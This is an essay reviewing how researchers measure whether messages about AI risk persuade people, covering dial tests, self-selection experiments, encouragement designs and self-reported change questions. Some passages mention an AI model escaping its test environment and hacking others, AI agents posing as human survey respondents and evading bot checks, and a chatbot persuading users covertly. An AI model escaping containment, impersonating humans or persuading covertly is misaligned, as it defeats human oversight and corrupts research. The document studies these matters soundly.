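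The scoring is also relative. Every question has one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last. The ranking could be the same whether all 18 messages made people more worried about AI or none did. This result therefore doesn't contradict the one from Hoes and Gilardi. People may rate AI as more dangerous after reading a message about extinction, even if they find it less compelling than one about their children.

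The ranking may still help someone choose a leaflet's headline. But Trippenbach and colleagues also call existential-risk messaging ineffective, on the basis of three messages. They note that a single line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Their stated aim was to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition. The gap between 43% and 3% in the petition experiment suggests that what people find compelling in a survey is a weak guide to whether they will act.

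Campaigners can also get feedback from dial tests, in which focus group participants typically turn a dial as they listen to a speech or script to show how they feel about each moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests on AI risk messages, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the July round, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

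In the August round, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the company Hugging Face. Participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible than in July, and Engagious concluded that the story "had a sizable persuasive effect".

The story may well have persuaded people, since it horrified many participants and most had not heard it before. But Engagious had changed other parts of the script too. The August version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanising. The news had also changed between the two rounds. Engagious mentions no control group or random assignment, so its comparison of July with August has the same weakness as any before-and-after survey. Testing both scripts in August, with participants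 randomly assigned to one or the other, would have addressed most of these problems.

The dial tests record reactions, which can be useful in themselves. The claim that AI makes people dumber failed in July because people who use AI did not think it was making them dumber. An experiment that compared only average beliefs would have shown that the message was weak, but not why.

### One more dose

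Almost everyone who joins a study in 2026 has already heard about AI risk. Political scientists call this earlier exposure pretreatment. Random assignment spreads it evenly between the groups but doesn't remove it.

Suppose people who have never encountered the argument put the risk at 10%. The first article they read raises their estimate by 10 percentage points, the second by 5 and the third by 2.5. If everyone in a study has already read two articles, the control group will average 25% and the group that reads a third will average 27.5%. The experiment correctly measures the effect of one more article as 2.5 points, but it can't detect the 15 points that the first two articles added to both groups' estimates before the study began.

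Hoes and Gilardi ran their first study about eight months after leading AI scientists and company heads had signed a widely reported statement on the risk of extinction, so many of their participants had probably seen similar headlines. If the effect of such headlines shrinks with repetition, the quarter-point increase likely understates their total effect. But the effect might not shrink, because some people ignore a warning until they have heard it several times.

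Earlier exposure also complicates the argument that Trippenbach and colleagues draw from polls. They note that three years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement, and that the share of people concerned about losing control of AI has stayed at around 60%. But we don't know what that share would have been without the warnings, so we can't tell whether the warnings failed or kept concern from falling.

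A study can ask participants about familiarity before showing them the message, then estimate the effect separately for newcomers. Kestin and Soares did not ask beforehand. *The As-If Machine* set the cutoff between familiar and unfamiliar participants in advance, so that nobody could move it later to produce a better result. As with the newcomers at Harvard, comparing the two groups shows where the effect is larger but not whether familiarity is the reason.

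A new argument avoids the problem for a while. Few of the participants in Engagious's August groups knew the Hugging Face story, so an experiment at that time could have measured something close to its full effect. The same experiment a year later would probably show a smaller effect, even if the story were just as persuasive.

### Attention and the people on the panel

Participants in an online experiment see the message alone on the screen and have to get past it to be paid. In a news feed, the same five headlines would appear among other posts, and many people would scroll past them. The experiment estimates the headlines' effect when people are made to look at them, which can be much larger than their effect in ordinary life.

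Paid participants can also skim. If half of the message group doesn't read the page, the measured effect will be about half the effect of reading it.

The results may also depend on who signs up. The first experiment in *The As-If Machine* required participants to have at least 100 earlier submissions on Prolific and an approval rating of 98%. Such rules keep out careless respondents, but they leave a sample of people who take surveys habitually. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their sample for ideology and gender, which corrects only for those two traits.

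An unusual sample can misstate the average effect if the message works differently on different people. If an argument adds 8 points among liberals and 2 among conservatives, a sample that is three-quarters liberal will show an average effect of 6.5, while an evenly divided public would show 5. Researchers who ask about politics can reweight the results to correct for it, but they can't correct for a trait they didn't measure, such as a willingness to take strangers' arguments seriously.

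### When the respondent is an AI

Since 2025, researchers have also had to ask whether survey panel respondents are human. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that kept a consistent identity and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. When Westwood gave it the materials of published experiments, it often identified the researchers' hypothesis, and its answers exaggerated the effect.

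That is worse for an experiment than careless clicking. Suppose a message raises risk estimates by 5 points among humans. If 6% of the sample click at random in both groups, the measured effect falls to 4.7. If those 6% are AI agents whose answers rise by 20 points when they see the message, the measured effect is

0.94 × 5 + 0.06 × 20 = 5.9

and if they make up 41% of the sample, it is about 11. Random assignment does not cancel this error, because the agents respond to the message they receive.

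Westwood had shown what an AI respondent could do, but not how many there are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reply to Westwood* that completing a single survey is much easier for an agent than staying on a panel undetected. Platforms such as Prolific track each member's identity, devices and behaviour over many studies, and look for suspicious patterns across accounts. One of the five who wrote the reply works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Another team, which had reported signs of bots in its own Prolific data, later accepted in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that those signs were insufficient evidence, though it still considers online behavioural studies vulnerable.

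Two studies in 2026 tried to measure how many survey responses came from AI agents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. It detected agents in 11 to 16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform, and the agents it detected looked more like older bots than modern AI. It found that differences in the quality of human answers were a much larger problem. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood had declined to collaborate and objected that outside researchers could not examine the tool.

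Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent check in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave their detection tests to 211 people in person to see how often real humans fail, and kept the five tests that best separated humans from AI agents. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five. On the seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was small enough to be due to chance.

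Some of those failures may come from humans who pasted in text or looked up answers. But the suspect responses did distort the results. When Zhang and colleagues asked about using AI to complete surveys, respondents who had failed the tests found it far more ethically acceptable than the rest did. One agent escaped detection after its designer studied the tests and practised on them. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so that kind of fraud would not have been profitable.

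Humans who get help from AI are harder to catch. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may not have been using a chatbot. In an experiment on AI risk, a participant who pastes the argument into a chatbot and reads the summary has received a different message from the one the researchers wrote.

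Researchers can ask participants not to use AI, block pasting, track keystrokes or hide instructions that only a machine would read. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), which tested such measures on 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, recommends combining several of them. Rilla and colleagues expect each measure to become less effective as AI systems improve. Spoken answers in a live video call are the strongest check, but they take far more staff time, and a participant may not want to tell an interviewer that the argument didn't persuade them.

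AI agents are unlikely to have answered the surveys in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which ran on Prolific in early 2024, before companies sold agents that could easily complete a survey on their own. Anyone who repeats the experiments now will have to check whether respondents are human.

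## Studies that let some participants choose

A book or a talk reaches only people who choose to read or hear it. An experiment that randomly assigns who receives the argument measures its average effect across those people and everyone else. Hovland expected people who choose exposure to respond less than others, but they may respond more because the subject interests them.

Which message an organiser should use can depend on whether the audience chose to hear it. Suppose one person in five would choose to hear a talk about AI risk. Talk X raises the risk estimates of these choosers by 5 points and everyone else's by 6.25. Talk Y raises choosers' estimates by 8 points and everyone else's by 1. An experiment that assigns people to the talks will find an average effect of 6 points for X and 2.4 for Y, so the organiser will book X. But if everyone in the audience came voluntarily, Y would raise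 their estimates by 3 points more than X.

### Adding a group that decides for itself

Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, proposed adding a free-choice group to a randomized experiment. Researchers randomly assign participants to three groups. The control group does not hear the talk, the assigned group hears it, and each member of the free-choice group decides whether to hear it. Researchers can identify the choosers, the people who would choose to hear the talk, only in the free-choice group. But because assignment is random, the share of choosers, a, should be about the same in all three groups.

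In the free-choice group, choosers hear the talk and the rest do not. In the control group, nobody hears it. The averages of these two groups therefore differ only because of what the talk did to choosers:

free-choice mean − control mean = a × effect on choosers

In the assigned group, everyone else hears the talk too, so its average differs from the free-choice average only because of what the talk did to them. Rearranging gives two formulas:

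effect on choosers = (free-choice mean − control mean) / a

effect on the rest = (assigned-exposure mean − free-choice mean) / (1 − a)

If talk X is on offer to the 1,000 people from the earlier example, the groups look like this:

| Group | Choosers (20%) | Everyone else (80%) | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | 25 | 30 |
| Assigned exposure | 55 | 31.25 | 36 |
| Free choice | 55 | 25 | 31 |

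Researchers can use the three group means and the 20% to calculate an effect of (31 − 30) / 0.2 = 5 points on choosers and (36 − 31) / 0.8 = 6.25 points on the rest.

The formula for choosers assumes that turning down the talk leaves people as they would have been in the control group. This may be false if the offer itself gets them thinking about extinction. The formula for the rest also assumes that choosers respond to an assigned talk as they would to one they chose. Suppose choosers resent having no say and gain only 3 points when assigned. The assigned group's mean then falls to 35.6, and the estimated effect on the rest falls from 6.25 to 5.75, even though the talk's actual effect on them is the same.

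### How many people it takes

Measuring the effect on choosers takes a far larger study than measuring the average effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

people. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the 6-point difference between the assigned group and the control group requires about 270 people per group. The effect on choosers is nearly as large, at 5 points. But four fifths of the free-choice group stay away, so it appears as a difference of only 1 point between two group means, and detecting that takes about 9,800 people per group. A study with 270 per group would put the effect on choosers at 5 points, give or take 21.

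The number of participants needed depends heavily on how popular the talk is. If half of all people would choose it and the effect on them were still 5 points, about 1,600 per group would be enough. If only 5% would choose it, the study would need more than 150,000 per group.

The same loss of precision occurs with real data. *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, the documentation for a software package, applies the formulas to part of the original data, using Republicans' ratings of Barack Obama. The estimated average effect was −5.6 with a margin of error of about 10, while the estimate for choosers was −9.5 with a margin of about 26. Neither estimate can be distinguished from zero, but the one for choosers is compatible with very large effects in either direction.

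A cheaper approach is to ask people in advance whether they would choose the talk, and then randomly assign only those who say yes. Detecting a 5-point difference among them takes about 390 people per group, if their estimates vary as much as everyone else's. If one person in five would choose the talk, the researchers would have to ask about 3,900 people to find enough. The weakness is that people do not always do what they say they will.

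### Stated preferences and actual choices

To find out how much that matters, de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, recorded both what people said they would read and what they picked when they had the chance. They wanted to know whether partisan news changes opinions or just attracts people who already hold them. Their 7,298 American participants went through five steps:

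1. Everyone said which of three sources they would choose to read: Fox News, which leans conservative; MSNBC, which leans liberal; or the Food Network, a cookery channel that served as the entertainment option.
2. Everyone answered demographic questions and completed distraction tasks, to reduce the influence of the first answer on any later choice.
3. Chance put half of the participants in an assigned-exposure condition and half in a free-choice condition.
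4. In the assigned condition, chance decided which source's article each person read. In the free-choice condition, people picked one of the three.
5. Everyone answered ten questions about marijuana and drug policy, which the researchers combined into a scale from 0 (most permissive) to 1 (most opposed to legalisation).

The researchers adapted the articles from real news stories. The Fox News and MSNBC versions were almost identical except for passages opposing or supporting legalisation, while the Food Network articles covered topics such as saving money on groceries.

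The study needed the first step because Gaines and Kuklinski's formulas work only with two options. With three, some members of the free-choice group read Fox News and others read MSNBC, so comparing that group's mean with the mean of the group assigned to the Food Network cannot separate the effects of the two news sources.

When people could choose, Republicans picked Fox News over MSNBC by 61% to 12%, and Democrats picked MSNBC over Fox News by 45% to 24%. Participants who preferred and read Fox News scored 0.16 higher on the scale than those who preferred and read MSNBC. Much of that gap must have existed beforehand, because the articles had much smaller effects when they were assigned at random. Reading Fox News instead of MSNBC raised scores by 0.04 among people who preferred entertainment, by 0.035 among those who preferred Fox News, and by a statistically insignificant 0.018 among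 those who preferred MSNBC. Years of watching the same channel may have helped create the original gap, but a study of one article can't detect that.

De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues found that people who sought out a partisan source could still be persuaded, and so could people who would have skipped it. The pattern was broadly similar in further experiments on fracking, charter schools and military strikes against the Islamic State. They also conclude that people who would rather avoid political news are the most open to persuasion by it, but their estimates support that ranking only weakly. The effect of 0.04 among people who preferred entertainment has a margin of error of about 0.03, so it is hardly distinguishable from the 0.035 among people who preferred Fox News.

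These estimates sort people by what they said they would read. In the free-choice condition, between 81% and 84% of each group picked the source they had named earlier in the same survey. Someone who says in March that they would attend a talk in May probably has more opportunity to change their mind than these participants did.

### Bounds when people don't do what they say

Nobody knows how the switchers differ from the people who kept to their stated choice, so Dean Knox and colleagues developed a way to calculate bounds, the lowest and highest effects compatible with the data.

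A simplified version for a talk shows the idea. Suppose 100 people say they would attend, but only 80 really would. An experiment that assigns the talk finds an average effect of 5 points across all 100, or 500 points in total. If the talk changes the other 20 people by x points on average, the effect on the 80 true choosers is

(500 − 20x) / 80

If x could be between −30 and +30, the effect on true choosers could be between −1.25 and +13.75, so the study can't show whether it is positive or negative. If it is reasonable to assume that x is between 0 and 10, the range narrows to between 3.75 and 6.25. The full method also has to account for people who say they would stay away and then come.

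De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues calculated both kinds of range. When they allowed the switchers to hold any opinion, they could not distinguish any of the effects on attitudes from zero. They then limited the difference in average opinion between people who said they would choose a source and people who actually chose it. For people who preferred entertainment, the range included zero once this limit reached 0.02 on the scale, or 0.01 after accounting for sampling error.

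The authors call their findings robust to reasonable but not large mismatches. That seems generous for the effects on attitudes, since 0.01 is a very small difference on a 0-to-1 scale. But the no-assumption range is too wide, because people who say they prefer Fox News plainly have something in common with people who read it. A study of AI risk could narrow the range by making the stated choice closer to the real one, for example by asking people to reserve a seat at a particular talk.

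The alternatives on offer also affect who chooses to read or hear an argument. The main study offered only one entertainment option because, when the researchers tried offering several, such a large majority picked entertainment that they would have needed a much bigger sample. About 70% of the main study's free-choice participants read partisan news, which would be an unrealistically high share for a political article on the open internet. A talk on AI risk that competes with two other lectures will draw a different audience from one that competes with everything else people could do that evening.

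### Inviting people at random

Dividing people into choosers and everyone else is a simplification, because people vary in how readily they opt in. Some would attend a talk in bad weather, some would go if a friend asked, and some would not go however much they were paid. *When Audiences Can Tune Out* (Srinivasan, 2025) proposes an experimental design for estimating how persuasive effects vary with this tendency.

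Organisers can study the people in the middle without assigning anyone to attend. In an encouragement design, chance decides who receives an invitation, a reminder or a payment, and everyone remains free to come or stay away. Both groups then contain the same mix of people who would come anyway, people who would never come and people who come only if encouraged. The first two kinds behave the same way with or without an invitation, so any difference between the group means must come from those whom the invitation brought in. This gives

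effect on people the invitation moves = (invited mean − uninvited mean) / (invited attendance − uninvited attendance)

Suppose 20% of people attend without an offer and 45% attend when offered $20. Later, the average risk estimate is 31 in the group without the offer and 32.5 in the group with it. The effect of attending on the extra 25% who came because of the offer is 1.5 / 0.25 = 6 points. The study would need about 4,400 people in each group to detect the 1.5-point difference reliably.

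The calculation requires that the invitation makes nobody stay away, and that it changes beliefs only by getting people to attend the talk. An invitation headed "Will AI kill us all?" could easily break the second condition. If it raised the estimate of everyone who received it by half a point, the difference between the groups would be 2 points instead of 1.5, and the talk's calculated effect would be 8 points instead of 6, because dividing by 0.25 multiplies the error by four. A plainly worded invitation to "a talk on technology" would be safer, although it might draw fewer people.

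David Broockman and Joshua Kalla used payments in this way to study television news. They paid a randomly chosen group of regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month in 2020, and compared them with viewers who received no such offer. Watching CNN changed what viewers believed about current events and moderated some of their political attitudes. Few of these people would have watched CNN without the money, so the result shows how CNN can affect people who normally avoid it, but not how it affects its usual audience. A study that paid people uninterested in AI to read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would likewise show how the book can affect people who would not otherwise read it, but not how it affects those who choose to.

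### Few people start the conversation

The gap between assigned exposure and free choice is especially wide for conversations with AI systems. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that conversations with AI in one large British study moved political attitudes by an average of about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. An organiser might conclude that a chatbot would make the case for AI risk better than a speaker.

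But researchers paid people to have most of these conversations. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested how many people would start one in response to an ad. The ad ran on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for chatting with an AI system. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 said at least one thing to the chatbot and 73 said at least two. Summaries that report 73 takers among 8,000 people leave out the 29 who said only one thing. Including them, only 1.2% of the people who saw the ad started a conversation, even though they were offered payment.

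Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of changing minds this way, but that estimate is much less certain than the take-up figure. Their first experiment assigned people on Prolific to discuss immigration with a chatbot. Support for the policy the chatbot argued for was about 13 percentage points higher than in the placebo group immediately afterwards and 5 points higher five weeks later. They assumed the same 5-point effect for people who responded to the ads, which put the cost at $53 per persuaded voter for the ad that offered $1, compared with $100 for a video ad that viewers can't skip.

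The assumption is that choosers respond like the average participant, which the design of Gaines and Kuklinski would test. Transcripts gave reason to doubt it, since they suggested that people from Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people from Meta. If the effect on the Meta users were half as large, the cost per vote would double to about $106. The $100 figure for the video ad is just as uncertain, because it assumes that the ad has 1% of the effect in real life that it has in an experiment, the lowest guess among 12 experts. The median guess of 14% would lower the cost to about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot's.

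Political campaigns have had similar trouble getting people to respond. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used a chatbot to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three in every thousand people contacted. Neither example involves AI risk, and people might be more willing to talk to a chatbot that a friend recommended.

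*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) describes a chatbot that argues AI could kill everyone. It reports 24 ratings from users, on a scale that runs up to "Completely changed my mind". These people chose to use the chatbot and then to rate it, so we can't tell from the ratings how it would affect anyone else. A researcher could learn more by randomly choosing who sees a link to the chatbot, counting how many start a conversation, and surveying everyone afterwards, including those who ignored the link.

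### When the argument comes up in passing

People who already use an AI system don't have to be persuaded to start a conversation with it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. Over eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some randomly chosen participants' existing views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary version of the chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

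That single conversation changed opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The eight weeks of covert persuasion changed them by 0.034, about a tenth as much. One reason is that many people never brought up a suitable topic. After five weeks, only a third of the participants in the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page for all users, and the share rose to 60%.

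Being in the covert group raised the share of people who met at least one of the assigned arguments by 51 percentage points. The formula for encouragement designs divides the effect of assignment by this increase, which gives an effect on the people reached of about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues report 0.068 from the unrounded figures. Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. Even among people who encountered the argument, the effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation.

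The covert arguments were much shorter, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. They could also have come up weeks before the survey, whereas the open conversation took place during it. The study doesn't show how much each of these differences mattered. But it does show that dividing by take-up doesn't recover the effect of a full conversation if people get only a passing remark in ordinary life.

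The covert figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use, too. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. They also chose basic income partly because it comes up naturally when people discuss work and money, and extinction from AI may come up less often.

### Choosing the right effect to measure

A school planning a compulsory lesson on AI risk needs to know the average effect of assigned exposure, because pupils can't opt out. The best test would assign some whole classes to have the lesson now and others to have it later. An online experiment with adults would give the wrong average if teenagers respond differently, and it would miss the effect of any resentment at having to sit through the lesson.

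For a book, the effect on choosers shows how much a typical reader's estimate changes. A publisher or funder may care more about the change across the whole population, which is the effect on choosers multiplied by their share. In the 1,000-person example, that is 5 × 0.2, or 1 point. The difference between the free-choice and control means gives this figure directly. It also reflects how many people the title and cover attract. A less alarming title that drew 30% of people and raised their estimates by 4 points would raise the population average by 1.2 points, despite the smaller effect on each reader.

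Some people who click on an ad for a talk would have come anyway, so the organiser needs to know how many extra people the ad brings in and how the talk affects them. An encouragement design can measure both. If the ad makes the argument itself, as a short video does, the organiser needs to know the average effect on everyone shown the ad, including those who look away.

Someone recruiting volunteers to write to their representatives may not need to change any beliefs. An audience like the one at Harvard, which was already worried before Soares spoke, could be ideal. To measure whether invitations lead to more letters, the organiser could invite a random half of a mailing list and count how many people in each half later wrote one.

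## Asking people whether they changed their minds

An organiser with no earlier survey or control group can still ask the audience a change question, such as "Did this talk make you more concerned about AI?" The question takes one line on a feedback form, and pollsters often ask questions like it. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) found nearly 200 change questions in American state and national polls from 2017 and 2018.

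To properly answer whether a talk changed their mind, a person has to work out what they think now, estimate what they would have thought without the talk, and compare the two.

### Reporting a position instead of a change

In 2017 a polling firm asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate, made them more or less likely to support him. About 29% said "more likely". Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway, and used the only question they had to say so. This is called response substitution, where people answer the question they want to answer instead of the one they were asked. For example, a diner who liked the service but hated the food may rate the service as terrible if the form asks only about service.

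People who are asked after a talk on AI whether they changed their minds may instead report how worried they are. Someone who has put the risk of extinction at 60% for years may choose "more concerned" because "no change", though accurate, sounds like indifference. A sceptic whose estimate rose from 2% to 5% may choose "no change" to show that they still aren't worried. If enough people answer this way, the share who say "more concerned" will mostly reflect how many were worried when they arrived. Audience selection will then look like persuasion, even though the organiser never compared the audience with anyone else.

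People who try to answer accurately can also misremember. Graham and Coppock summarise studies that followed people over time and found that they tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they really were. Most people have no record of what they thought about AI last spring, so they probably start from their current view and assume it has not changed much. This hides real persuasion. But people also exaggerate how much they have changed for the better, so someone proud of having recognised a danger may remember being more complacent than they were.

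### Checking self-reports against experiments

Graham and Coppock tested change questions with 11 pieces of political information, most of them probably new to participants. For ten of these, they also ran a randomised experiment, which gave them an unbiased estimate of the change to compare with what people reported.

One case concerned Tony Cornish, a former Republican state legislator in Minnesota. A Democratic colleague had accused him of making inappropriate sexual comments, which he denied. Some participants read a short profile of Cornish that included the accusation, then said whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him against a moderate Democrat. Others said how likely they were to support him before answering the change question. The experiment randomly assigned people to read the profile with or without the accusation, and everyone rated their support on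 a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Said the accusation made them less likely to support him | 86.8% | 24.3% |
| Said so after first giving their current level of support | 63.0% | 38.3% |
| Effect in the experiment, in scale points | +0.02 | −2.01 |

Judging by the change question, the accusation seemed to reduce support for Cornish mainly among Democrats. In the experiment, it had almost no effect on Democrats and a large effect on Republicans. The groups were small, with 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answering the change question on its own, and the experimental estimates have margins of error of about 0.6 points, but this uncertainty is far too small to explain the reversal.

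Having Democrats state their level of support for Cornish before asking them about change cut the share who said "less likely" by 24 points. Once they had said that they opposed him, fewer of them used the change question to say it again. Some may really have hardened against him, and the experiment would have missed this in anyone whose support was already "nearly zero". But if hardening explained their answers, stating their support first should not have made much difference.

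Across nine of the 11 pieces of information, asking people for their current opinion first reduced the share reporting any change by 10 percentage points. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*, which corrects some of the article's figures, puts the reduction at 13.5 points among Democrats, 7.9 among Republicans and 2.2 among independents. Independents may have had less of a position to express, though the differences between the groups are uncertain.

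Asking people to state their opinion first does not fully solve the problem. When participants read a list of what was in the 2017 tax law, 70% of Republicans said the list had made them more supportive of the law and none said less. Among Republicans who first stated their opinion of the law, 30% said more supportive and 11% said less. The experiment found only small effects in both parties, and none could be distinguished from zero.

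### Asking for two positions

Graham and Coppock's alternative is the counterfactual question. It first asks for the person's present opinion, then asks what their opinion would have been if they had not known the information. The researcher does the subtraction:

reported effect = present answer − guessed answer without the information

People can state their position in the first answer, so they have less reason to use the second to express it. This also measures the change in points instead of just as "more" or "less".

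For an audience, call the average guess G. With A₁ and A₀ as before, the attenders' averages with and without the talk:

A₁ − G = (A₁ − A₀) + (A₀ − G)

The reported effect is wrong by as much as people misjudge what they would have said without the argument. If a talk raises an audience's average answer from 50 to 55 but people guess that they would have said 53 without it, they will report 2 points of a 5-point effect. If they guess 45, they will report 10 points.

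The experiments show how large this error can be. In the Cornish case, the average change estimated from counterfactual questions was −0.49 among Democrats and −1.07 among Republicans. Republicans did change more in the experiment, but by about twice that estimate, and the experiment did not find the small change among Democrats. Across all ten experiments, with each party counted separately, the counterfactual estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in six of 20 cases.

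Change questions gave estimates with the opposite sign from the experiment in 12 of the 20 cases, compared with three for counterfactual questions. Random guessing would get about ten wrong. This count somewhat overstates the errors of both formats, because when the true effect is close to zero, the sign of the experimental estimate is largely due to chance.

Counterfactual questions can also look more reliable than they are. Among Democrats in the Cornish case, the counterfactual estimate's margin of error was about a third of the experiment's. An experiment would need more than eight times as many people to match that. But according to the errata, the estimate's margin of error excluded zero, although the experiment found no effect. Asking more people would narrow the margin without making their guesses more accurate.

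### Later tests

Several later studies confirm that the two formats give different answers. In SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, 43% of people who got a change question said that a new COVID variant had not affected their concern about the disease. Among those who got counterfactual questions, the figure was 73%.

*Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?* (Barari, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is a closer parallel to surveys of AI risk because it used a scale from 0 to 100. In June 2023, soon after prosecutors charged Donald Trump with mishandling classified documents, the researchers randomly assigned 5,011 Americans to either the change question or the counterfactual questions. Among Republican primary voters asked the change question, 43% said the indictment made them more likely to vote for Trump and 16% said less likely. On average, those asked the counterfactual questions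 put their chance of voting for him at 64.1% and guessed that they would have said 65.7% without the indictment.

The gap remained on the finer scale. Even when Barari and colleagues counted a one-point difference as a change, far fewer party voters reported moving further in the direction they already leaned than with the change question. This makes it less likely that the gap comes only from small changes that the counterfactual format misses on a seven-point scale, where a person whose view shifts slightly may give the same answer twice. *Are Trump's Indictments Rallying His Base?* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that more than half of the Republicans who reported any change put it at less than 5 points.

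Nearly everyone had heard about the indictment, so Barari and colleagues could not run an experiment to test which format was right. Walker, Huber and Lockhart were better able to check. They were surveying the same large panel of Americans every four weeks in 2024, and one round was under way when a New York jury convicted Trump of falsifying business records. Among people who had supported Trump a month earlier, those who answered after the verdict were about as likely to still support him as those who answered just before it. Yet about 60% of these supporters said the verdict had made them much more likely to vote for him.

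Answers to the counterfactual questions were also wrong, but in the opposite direction. Before the verdict, about 10% of Trump's supporters said they would vote for him if the jury acquitted him but not if it convicted him. After the conviction, this group did not turn against him. They had been weak supporters all along and had often drifted away from him in earlier months. They had probably used the hypothetical question to express how weak their support was, which is a subtler form of response substitution.

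This was a hard test because people had to forecast their reaction to an event instead of looking back on it, and because they compared conviction with acquittal, whereas the panel compared conviction with not knowing. But the panel also found no effect among supporters who had not expected a conviction, so the different comparisons can't explain the whole error. Counterfactual questions reduce a large bias, but they don't make people reliable judges of their own persuasion.

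### Three minutes of reading about AI

*Effective AI Outreach*, by Noah Wilson, reports a pilot study that relied on change questions. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts. One described experts' concerns, one explained why an AI might pursue its goals too literally, one compared humanity to an eight-year-old hiring someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and one told a story about gradually losing control of AI. Twenty were Wilson's friends and family, and the other 80 came from Prolific. They spent an average of three minutes on the survey, including the reading.

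The main question was "Has this reading impacted your concern about catastrophic risks from AI", with loss of control and human extinction as examples. The answers were:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Less concerned | 2% |
| No change | 19% |
| Slightly more concerned | 27% |
| Moderately more concerned | 31% |
| Much more concerned | 21% |

Wilson adds the last three rows to get 79% and concludes that public concern about AI is highly tractable. The study can't support that conclusion because Wilson never asked how concerned people were, either before or after reading. A reader who had worried about AI for years could easily have chosen "much more concerned" to express that worry. Friends and family, whom Wilson mentions having talked to about AI risk for months, may also have wanted to please him.

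The answer options add to the problem, because three of the five indicate increased concern and only one indicates a decrease. If people had clicked at random, 60% would have reported more concern. Wilson scored the answers from −1 to +3, so random clicking would have produced an average of +1. The actual average was +1.5.

Wilson also reports an effect size of 0.228, a medium effect by the usual convention. This statistic measures how much average concern differed between readers of the four texts, so it would be zero if all four had raised concern by the same large amount. It therefore doesn't support Wilson's claim that the texts had a moderate impact on concern. Wilson acknowledges that the differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance.

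The comparison between texts is still the soundest part of the design. Wilson assigned the texts at random, so readers' earlier worries should not favour any one of them. The story about losing control scored highest, at 1.88, and the explanation of literal goals scored lowest, at 1.24. With only 25 people per text, this result is tentative, but it is a reason to test the story again.

The texts may well have raised concern. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys on the same platform, participants gave higher risk estimates after reading or watching news items. A direct test would also have been affordable. Wilson paid about $1.57 per Prolific participant, so the two groups of 390 needed to detect a 5-point effect on risk estimates would have cost roughly $1,230. An experiment with only 100 people would probably have been inconclusive, whereas asking people whether they changed their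 minds nearly always produces a figure that looks like a result.

### Interviews with 97 AI researchers

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, tried a much more intensive form of persuasion. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all were chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and asked whether the researchers found them valid.

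In late July, Gates emailed 86 of them, leaving out the 11 who had already agreed to let Gates publish their transcripts. Gates first asked for that permission, then asked whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take new actions in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15%) reported new actions.

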